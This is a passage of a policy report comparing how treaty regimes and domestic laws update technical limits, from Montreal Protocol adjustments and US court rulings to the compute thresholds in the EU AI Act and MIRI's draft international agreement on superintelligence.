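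Randolph also relied on the parties' behaviour. When they met in 2005 to set the next year's exemptions, they neither criticised the United States nor began non-compliance proceedings. This is weak evidence of what they intended, because governments often have diplomatic reasons not to confront a large member, and because the parties renewed their commitment to the conditions at the same meeting.

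His best-known argument uses an imagined treaty with Germany and France to conserve fuel. If the Senate approved it and officials of the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he argued, nobody would think that American law had changed. But that treaty specifies no method and gives nobody the power to choose one, whereas the protocol bans a particular chemical and lets its parties decide the exceptions.

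The comparison also does not explain the quantities. Production after 2004 was lawful only to the extent that the parties permitted it. If EPA had authorised 9,000 tonnes of new production instead of 7,659, it would arguably have broken the ban in the protocol itself, whether or not the parties' decision was law. The court did not have to consider this because EPA had kept to the permitted quantities.

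Judge Edwards agreed with the result but thought the ruling "precise and limited". He objected that an earlier case Randolph had used, about the International Court of Justice, was irrelevant, and stressed that it was unsettled whether American courts had to apply that court's judgments. The Supreme Court partly answered this question in 2008, when it held in *Medellín v. Texas* that one such judgment bound the United States internationally but was not enforceable domestic law.

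### Adjustments and the Clean Air Act

The court did not decide whether adjustments are law. The judges noted that Congress had included adjustments in its definition of the protocol, and the ban on methyl bromide that they took for granted came from an adjustment. But Randolph's constitutional worry applies at least as strongly to adjustments, which also bypass the Senate. The definition shows that Congress wanted adjustments to count as part of the protocol, but not that it had the power to accept them in advance.

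Section 606 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1990, largely avoids this problem. If the parties modify the protocol to reduce a substance faster than the Act does, EPA must set a stricter schedule by regulation, after public notice and comment. That regulation, rather than the parties' vote, binds companies. EPA reports that it has accelerated the American phase-out under the Act.

The weakness of section 606 is timing. It gives EPA no deadline unless someone petitions for a rule. EPA then has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, a year to finish. Even if someone petitioned on the day the parties adopted an adjustment, EPA could take about 18 months, while adjustments have taken effect internationally in seven to ten months. After the 2007 adjustment, EPA published its rule for the stricter 2010 limits on HCFCs in December 2009, more than two years after the meeting but just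 before the limits applied. An agency would not have that much time if a compute threshold were meant to apply within months.

Congress has also used a static reference. In 1998 it told EPA to end methyl bromide production on a schedule no stricter than the protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". American law had previously required production to end in 2001, so the change postponed the ban by four years. If the parties had later moved the protocol's deadline forward, EPA would have had to follow the 1998 schedule or argue that section 606 overrode that schedule.

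### Whether the Senate consents in advance

Under Article II of the U.S. Constitution, the President needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether consent to a treaty with a fast amendment procedure also covers changes later made through it.

Those who think the Senate's consent to the Montreal Protocol covers later adjustments point out that senators could read the adjustment clause before they approved the protocol in 1988. They argue that an adjustment carries out a bargain the Senate already accepted, much as shareholders who approve a company's articles accept later decisions by its board. American governments have generally acted on this view and have not asked the Senate to approve each adjustment, or each tacit amendment to a shipping convention. The main objection is that the argument has no obvious limit. If consent to a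 procedure were always enough, the Senate could approve one treaty that had a vague aim and allowed changes by majority vote, and never vote on that subject again.

In 2003, the law professor Curtis Bradley argued that courts should presume that decisions of international bodies are not self-executing, meaning that courts cannot apply them as domestic law until Congress or an authorised agency acts. The United States could then accept binding changes abroad without letting foreign delegates write American law. Edward Swaine, whose 2004 article the D.C. Circuit cites, was less worried about delegation. In his view, an international body can spread power more widely, which is one purpose of separating powers. Julian Ku, whom the court also cites, had taken a more critical view in 2000.

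*NRDC v. EPA* comes close to Bradley's position, although the court reached it by interpreting one statute. A week after the ruling, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, argued that the decision had wider implications than a prominent human-rights case of the same month. A later case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), treats the constitutional passage as dicta, which do not bind later courts. Both assessments seem fair. The ruling is a strong warning to anyone who relies on a treaty body's decisions alone, but another court could still uphold a clear statute that adopts them.

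The Senate can also set terms for its advance consent. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the President to tell one of its committees about any proposal to add a chemical to the schedules and to report on the likely effect on American industry. Senators could therefore learn of a proposal before it took effect. The Senate insisted on a vote only for full amendments, so the convention's fast track remained usable.

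The dispute matters less for AI because the United States would almost certainly need a statute to license private training runs. It is harder to determine how far Congress could incorporate other governments' future decisions into that statute by reference.

### The Supreme Court on delegation

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may delegate rule-making to an international body, so its recent cases on American agencies are the closest guide. Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935 (*Harvard Law Review*, "FCC v. Consumers' Research," 2025).

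In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a dispute over a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, the Court declined by six votes to three to tighten the test. The Congressional Research Service's analysis of the same title (2025) describes a feature that closely resembles tacit acceptance. Each quarter a private non-profit company projects the fund's costs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the projections, and they count as approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days.

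The majority held that the company only advises and that the FCC decides. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency gave it readily. An American statute for the 60-state AI agreement could copy this design. The agreement's technical body would recommend a threshold, and an American agency would publish it and have a fixed time to change or reject it.

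The comparison is limited, however, because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures, whereas no American agency would have that control over an international panel. If the statute required the agency to accept the panel's number, the agency would no longer be making the decision. A statute that let the agency refuse the number would in effect give the United States an opt-out, which other parties might not accept.

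US appeals courts also disagree about enforcement by outside bodies. A private authority that polices doping in American horse racing can investigate, fine and sue, subject to later review by a federal agency. One appeals court found these enforcement powers unconstitutional, and another upheld them. The Congressional Research Service reports that requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026. An AI agreement whose own inspectors could penalise companies directly would probably face a similar challenge in the United States.

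Vague statutes are a separate problem. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a law allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise highly consequential powers, and they rejected an exception for foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Thomas, who dissented, argued that the Constitution lets Congress delegate its power over foreign trade, but not its power to make rules for private conduct at home. Under his distinction, Congress could more easily delegate the power to limit chip exports than the power to limit domestic training runs, but no majority has adopted this view.

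In June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the American statute on HFCs. A refrigerant company had argued that Congress gave EPA too much freedom to decide which companies could take part in the market (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit had upheld the statute because Congress set out a detailed programme and left EPA to share out the allowances. The justices gave no reasons for their refusal (Clark, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, 2026), so it leaves the statute in force without endorsing it.

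### The European Union, Britain and China

In the European Union, ministers take the political decision before the vote abroad. Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies when a body set up by an agreement is about to adopt an act with legal effects. The Commission proposes a position, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopts it, usually by qualified majority. The European Parliament must consent to many agreements when the EU joins them, but it is only kept informed about these later positions and does not vote on them. The procedure does not cover changes to an agreement's institutions.

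The EU's Court of Justice applies the article broadly. In *Germany v Council* (2014), it held that the Council could set a position on recommendations from an international wine organisation that the EU had not joined, because EU law gave those recommendations effect. In *Commission v Germany* (2019), it found Germany in breach of EU law for voting against the agreed position in an international rail body. A member state that is outvoted in the Council can therefore have to support the change in the international body.

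The Court of Justice has also been more willing than the D.C. Circuit to apply the decisions of treaty bodies. In *Sevince* (1990), a Turkish worker in the Netherlands relied on decisions of the council that ran the association agreement between Turkey and the European Economic Community. The court ruled that such decisions were part of Community law and that individuals could rely on them in national courts if they were clear and precise enough. Individuals could invoke even an unpublished decision against the authorities, though the authorities might not be able to apply it against them.

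In Britain, by contrast, a treaty changes domestic law only if Parliament legislates. For shipping, Parliament has done this in advance, through a 2015 amendment to the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 that lets ministers write regulations referring to an international instrument as modified from time to time. Britain's 2020 regulations on safety of navigation use this power for a chapter of the SOLAS convention. When governments at IMO amend that chapter and the amendment takes effect for Britain, the British rules for ships change without new regulations.

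Parliament's general check on treaties does little in these cases. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. But a government that accepts an amendment by staying silent does not ratify it, so there is no obvious point at which the check applies. The shipping ministry has promised to announce coming changes in a statement to both Houses and a notice to the industry, but neither House has to approve the changes.

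China's 1990 law on concluding treaties takes the most conservative approach on paper. Under Article 19, amendments follow the same procedure as the original treaty, so the body that ratified or approved the treaty, either the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress or the State Council (China's cabinet), must also approve the amendment. This fits China's opt-in declaration under the Stockholm Convention. The Standing Committee approved the listing of the flame retardant HBCDD in July 2016, three years after the parties agreed to it. The committee normally meets every two months, so preparation inside the ministries probably took far longer than the wait for a vote.

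China's 1990 law has no separate procedure for changes that take effect without acceptance, such as Montreal Protocol adjustments. If an AI agreement used the same rule, China could comply by treating each new threshold as an administrative matter, or it could demand an opt-in clause like the one it uses for chemicals. Its record on chemicals suggests it would ask for the clause.

### Approval, court review and notice

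A legislature that joins an agreement with a fast procedure gives up its vote on each change. Drafters can limit this loss by confining fast changes to a stated range and requiring ratification for anything outside it. They can also delay each change long enough for legislators to react, but without an opt-out, legislators could only comply or break the treaty. In American law, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, as Edwards noted in *NRDC v. EPA*, but other countries can still hold the United States to its promise. Drafters cannot eliminate the loss entirely, because a legislature that can veto each change for its own country has not really accepted the fast procedure.

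Court review is similarly limited, because under section 606 companies can challenge only the parts of the domestic rule that EPA itself decided. In *Arkema v. EPA* (2010), chemical companies persuaded the D.C. Circuit to set aside part of the rule that followed the 2007 adjustment, because of how EPA had treated past transfers of production rights. The national total came from the protocol and was not in dispute. Drafters can give judges more to examine by having a national agency issue the binding rule and by requiring the international body to publish its reasons. They could also set up an international panel to hear complaints. But a national court cannot change a limit for other states, and if it strikes down the domestic rule, its government may breach the agreement.

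People who want stricter enforcement are also at a disadvantage, as NRDC was. A legislature can protect them by writing the international limits and any attached conditions into a statute that citizens can enforce. However, the government can then no longer quietly settle disagreements with other states about those conditions.

Notice is the problem drafters can do the most to fix. The public comment period under section 606 comes after the parties have adopted a schedule, so comments can affect how EPA applies the limit but not the limit itself. The security researchers who objected to the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software were too late for the same reason. To influence the result, affected companies and researchers need to hear of a proposal before the vote abroad. The protocol's six-month notice period and the Senate's condition on chemical schedules both make that possible. In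 the EU, companies can lobby while the Council prepares its position. Early notice would help less if the case for a lower AI threshold rested on intelligence reports or a company's unpublished tests, because a government could announce the proposed number but might be unable to explain the reasons for it.

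## How draft AI agreements and existing AI rules provide for updates

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computation a developer may use to train one. The evidence on updating such limits therefore comes from a few domestic laws, mainly the European Union's, and from drafts that no government has adopted.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding AI treaty. Its parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no list, schedule or threshold that could go out of date. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, which is a Hard Veto procedure in Bélanger and Morin's terms. This does little harm to general principles, but if the treaty included a compute threshold, the parties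 would probably never change it under this procedure.

### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to open government talks on AI.

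At a second summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the next round of talks by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" for AI, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The White House gave no start date for the channel. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, points out that the White House also left open which incidents would trigger a warning and what each side would have to disclose.

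In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that the United States and China each first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. If they set that threshold, they would also need a way to revise it, and their experience with it would be the first direct evidence of how they handle updates. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

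In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had established the dialogue and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The same day, Trump told a wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports both positions. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s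 best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Press accounts of the summit mention no results from a November round of the dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### The European Union's power to change its threshold

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains a compute threshold and a fast way to change it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not forbid training above the threshold.

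Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, the same kind of instrument it uses to update the EU's export-control list. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the new figure and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can stop the change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. An objection requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the new threshold applies in all 27 member states without national ratification. If consultation and drafting take two months, the whole process would take roughly five to eight months.

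The legislators gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke the power at any time. A comparable safeguard in a treaty between states would need a body that could withdraw the power without a unanimous vote.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power. Its guidelines of July 2025 kept the 10²⁵ figure and introduced another number, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is "general-purpose". The Parliament and the Council had no formal right to object to the new figure, because guidelines only explain how the Commission reads the law. Officials can thus adjust a rule's reach through interpretation, with less control from legislators than if they changed the threshold itself. Courts can still disagree with the interpretation.

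The Act also reduces the harm from an outdated threshold. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such a model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but its parties would have to trust a central body to judge individual models, which involves more discretion than applying a fixed threshold.

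Two American rules have weaker arrangements for updates. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and told the Commerce Secretary to update the criteria regularly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the Secretary's power to update them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. From 2027 a state agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

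### How far the proposed thresholds differ

The thresholds in laws and proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Rule or proposal | Training FLOP | Consequence above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | 10²⁶ | Published safety information and incident reports |
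| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ | Ban |

Some of the difference comes from purpose, since a government may require reports at a level where it would not ban anything. But the lowest and highest figures are both for bans meant to prevent AI that humans cannot control. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the estimate MIRI's researchers use, a thousandfold gap amounts to about six years of algorithmic progress. Negotiators who start that far apart may settle on a figure that few of them like. The first proposals to update it would then probably reopen the original argument, however the technology had changed.

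### MIRI's draft: the limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that human extinction would follow if developers used present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Negotiations on limits are the third of six stages in their plan, after secure communication channels like the one Washington and Beijing are now discussing.

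The draft has four rules on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This rule covers the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above 10²⁴ by mid-2025.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs advance notice, access to its code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
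- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a threshold of 10²⁴ training operations because it is below the scale at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, which leaves some room for algorithms to improve. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

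How officials count operations can decide whether a run is legal. The draft uses either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and breaks the ban. A change to the conversion rule could therefore matter as much as a change to the threshold.

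The limits also depend on one another. Owners may keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By the draft's estimate, 16 such chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If the parties lowered the training threshold for the ban to 10²³ FLOP, the same unmonitored chips could cross it in about 73 days. The parties would probably have to lower the chip limit as well, which an update procedure covering only the training threshold would not allow.

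### MIRI's draft: who can change them

A technical body headed by a Director-General would run the agreement under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council would act only by consensus.

If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the 60-state AI agreement used this rule and the Director-General lowered its threshold on 1 March 2030, the new threshold would apply in all 60 states that day. It would expire on 31 March unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The other 58 states' views would not affect the outcome.

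This is the quickest procedure in this report, but the draft leaves several points open. It does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31, which would turn a temporary power into a lasting one. It does not restrict emergency changes to tighter limits, although its reference to security risks suggests that purpose. It also does not cover a run that was legal when it started but would exceed the new limit. Domestic law could slow the change too, because a national agency would need standing authority to apply whatever figure the Director-General announced.

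The rule for ordinary technical changes is less clear. In one article the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. In another it "may change" definitions subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands until a member objects. If the Council does not act, the old rule stays in place under the first reading, but the new one takes effect under the second. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so a member could undo a change years later.

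Consensus protects the limits against pressure to loosen them, as Scher and colleagues intend, but it also lets either power block a tighter limit. Two other clauses reduce that risk. The technical body can order a pause in a class of monitored training runs until it considers them safe, with no 30-day limit, though a Council member could veto the order. Since every run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, either government can also refuse runs individually without changing any threshold. If China blocked lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, American inspectors could still reject every run above 10²³, including those in China.

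Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. If each side retaliated, training above 10²² FLOP would stop everywhere except where both had accepted an exemption, such as one for medical technology. MIRI would probably prefer that outcome to an outdated threshold, but a government might see it as a reason to leave the agreement. Inspectors have no authority over runs below 10²² FLOP, and the two powers would have to agree before monitoring could extend to them. Scher and colleagues say models of that size have so far seemed harmless but better algorithms could change this.

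To change the main text, the Council sends all parties a proposed amendment with an explanation, then adopts it by consensus among its own members. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore, and may attend a review conference every three years.

### The earlier version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier text that MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It states that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Its limits on training are almost the same, but its institutions resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

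| | Website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council | United States and China at first |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members voting | Consent of both |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reported, and approved if the agency does not respond in 30 days | Written approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
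| Exemptions | Two thirds of the Council | Technical body, subject to either member's veto |
| Amending the main text | All parties | Council alone |

In the website version, the Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can keep a lower threshold, and no member has a veto. The elected members could outvote the United States and China together. As the two largest AI powers, those countries would probably demand a veto, for the reasons Buchanan and Tullock give, and they have one in the later draft.

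Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement stays more flexible when fewer parties have to approve a change. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a change, as assumed earlier, two members would both agree 81 per cent of the time, five would all agree 59 per cent of the time, and 15 would all agree only 21 per cent of the time. The 81 per cent figure is probably too high for rivals such as the United States and China.

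Article XIV, the amendment clause in the website version of *If Anyone Builds It*'s draft agreement, contains two rules that are hard to reconcile. Amendments to the main text need acceptance by all parties, with no negative votes. But changes recommended by the Council count as approved if no party objects within 90 days. The second rule resembles one in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the clause does not specify what happens if a party objects, or whether the rule applies to amendments, technical changes or both.

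Which procedure applies greatly affects speed, because the parties could rewrite the treaty in three months by staying silent but might need many years to collect every acceptance. The commentary adds to the confusion by citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the model. Amendments to that treaty need a majority of the parties, while the website version requires acceptance by all of them.

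Thresholds avoid this problem because Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* sends changes to them through the Council. The same article sets a 30-day approval rule for training runs but lets the agency extend its review as often as it likes. A developer may therefore wait indefinitely, and can only appeal to the Director-General or the Council.

### What the other parties would give up

MIRI's November 2025 draft lets two states amend the whole agreement, including the limits it sets, without a vote by the other members. Members of the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, take part in the decisions that bind them. The UN Security Council binds states that have no seat on it, but amendments to the UN Charter need ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Council.

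Parties outside the Council also have no vote on daily decisions. If an Indian university wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, it would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, could not sell it abroad without consent from both Council members, the United States and China. The technical body passes everything it learns to those two governments unfiltered, and other parties have no right to the same information. Any party may request an inspection of a suspicious site, but either Council member can block it, even if the site is its own.

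A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a location the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be exposed to what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Most parties would therefore accept a change that did them considerable harm rather than withdraw.

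States that stay out would be no safer, since they would lose access to AI chips and could also face protective actions. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join because of American and Chinese influence, shared infrastructure, greater awareness of the risks and, if necessary, sanctions. They also offer some concessions to parties outside the Council: only Council members pay for the technical body, the Council can invite other parties to its debates, and it may later admit states with significant power over AI. However, each new member would gain a veto, which would make updates harder.

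The current positions of China and the United States do not fit this design well. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position is closer to the website version. Trump opposes global rules of either kind.

### Other ways to design the updates

In the commentary on its website version, If Anyone Builds It suggests different update procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each definition affects the parties and how quickly technology could make it outdated. This seems the most useful idea in either text. For example, a conversion rule for 32-bit operations could change quickly by technical decision, while the ban itself could change only within an agreed range or by ratification.

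*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that enforce agreed rules themselves and accept new ones only with valid cryptographic signatures from those who govern the agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect the parties to renegotiate continually. A signed update could reach every chip much faster than a government could write a regulation, so nearly all the delay would come from reaching agreement.

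If the parties fail to agree on an update, the result would then depend on the chips' default. If the old rules stay in place, a state that benefits from them would still have reason to block the update. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which chips stop working unless several parties keep renewing their approval. The agreement would in effect expire without renewal, but each party could also shut down the others' data centres by withholding approval. The hardware is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a state covertly trying to break them, and in late 2025 they saw no significant progress.

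A treaty could also rely less on its compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty. Developers training above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. An outdated threshold would do less harm under this treaty than under a ban on training above the threshold, because auditors would still examine each large model. However, the institutes would need far more authority than they have now, and audit standards can also become outdated.

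Few proposals explain how to loosen limits. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending their ban, including several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They don't propose a way to measure any of these conditions or an independent body to certify that they have been met. Under their draft the Council would decide, so one member could keep the ban in place even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

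### Candidate technical bodies

All of these designs need experts who know what current models can do. For the Montreal Protocol, engineers could learn most of what they needed from manufacturers that used the chemicals. In AI, a few companies hold much of the important evidence, and it often concerns models they have not released. A technical body therefore needs access to those models as well as a mandate to recommend changes.

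The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military uses, and they have no right to test models. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members, which would limit their influence on any agreement that needed American consent. The panel could tell all governments that an old threshold no longer matched the evidence, but it could not propose a new one without a change to its mandate.

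National AI institutes have better access. The British and American institutes have tested several models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. They belong to an international network that nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024 to develop shared testing methods. The network cannot set rules, companies can stop cooperating with an institute, and China is not a member. The US–China dialogue could partly make up for China's absence if the two governments exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects. Triolo told VOA that existing safety institutions might also supply staff for the incident channel.

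| Body | Access to unreleased models | Power over a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Only through members' voluntary agreements | None |
| European Commission | Legal power to demand documents and test models that the AI Act covers | Can change it unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| Technical body in MIRI's draft | Code, data and copies of the model for runs above 10²² FLOP | Can change it alone for 30 days |

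The European Commission has access and authority, but other governments would be very unlikely to accept the EU's executive as a neutral judge, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The technical body in MIRI's draft would have the fullest access and would be required to use its tests of models to judge whether the thresholds need revising. Because it would have to share everything with two governments, developers elsewhere would have a strong reason to withhold what they could.

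Access also affects how well the experts can explain their advice. If they recommend a lower threshold because of tests on an unreleased model, the developer may object to publishing the results, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. If the results stayed secret, states without a Council seat would have to accept a tighter limit based on evidence they could not see. Similar secrecy seems to have delayed the listing of the Novichoks.

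## Could these procedures keep pace with AI?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days to list the Novichok agents, but the agents did not become more toxic in that time. A compute threshold does weaken while governments debate it, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. Whether a given delay is tolerable therefore depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

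### How fast AI systems improve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the length that models can manage has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.7 months.

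Suppose the best model could handle five-hour tasks when a government proposed an update, and the update took effect 600 days later. By then, the best model could handle tasks of about 40 hours if task length doubled every 196 days, or about 90 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

These figures are rough, especially for recent models. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. A month later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) described a mistake that had inflated recent results. Correcting it cut some of them by 20 per cent. Equal multiples of human time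 also do not represent equal gains in AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

The tests also favour work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which reports METR's latest measurements of public models, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI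 handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. An agreement meant to govern AI's use in long research projects may therefore have more time than the doubling rates suggest. For cyberattacks, where success is easy to check, the faster rates are probably the better guide.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

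A more useful number for a compute threshold is E, the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. If E is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach this year will take a third of that next year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability increases with computation, since Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each family. It counts any improvement beyond what extra computation would produce as efficiency. The result depends heavily on the family, with the two older ones giving an E of 5 and 4 and the newest giving 20.

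*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with record-low computation. The lines give estimates from 2× to almost 30,000× per year, so the median is more reliable than the average. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attributes much of the gain to better training data.

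| Estimate | E | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older figure that MIRI cites | 3 | – | The first stage of training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | The most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues | 9 | 3 to 40 | The models with the best algorithms |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI, median | 16 | – | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |
| MIRI, weighted average | About 60 | – | The same |
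| MIRI, forecast for the next year | 20 | 2 to 200 | The same |

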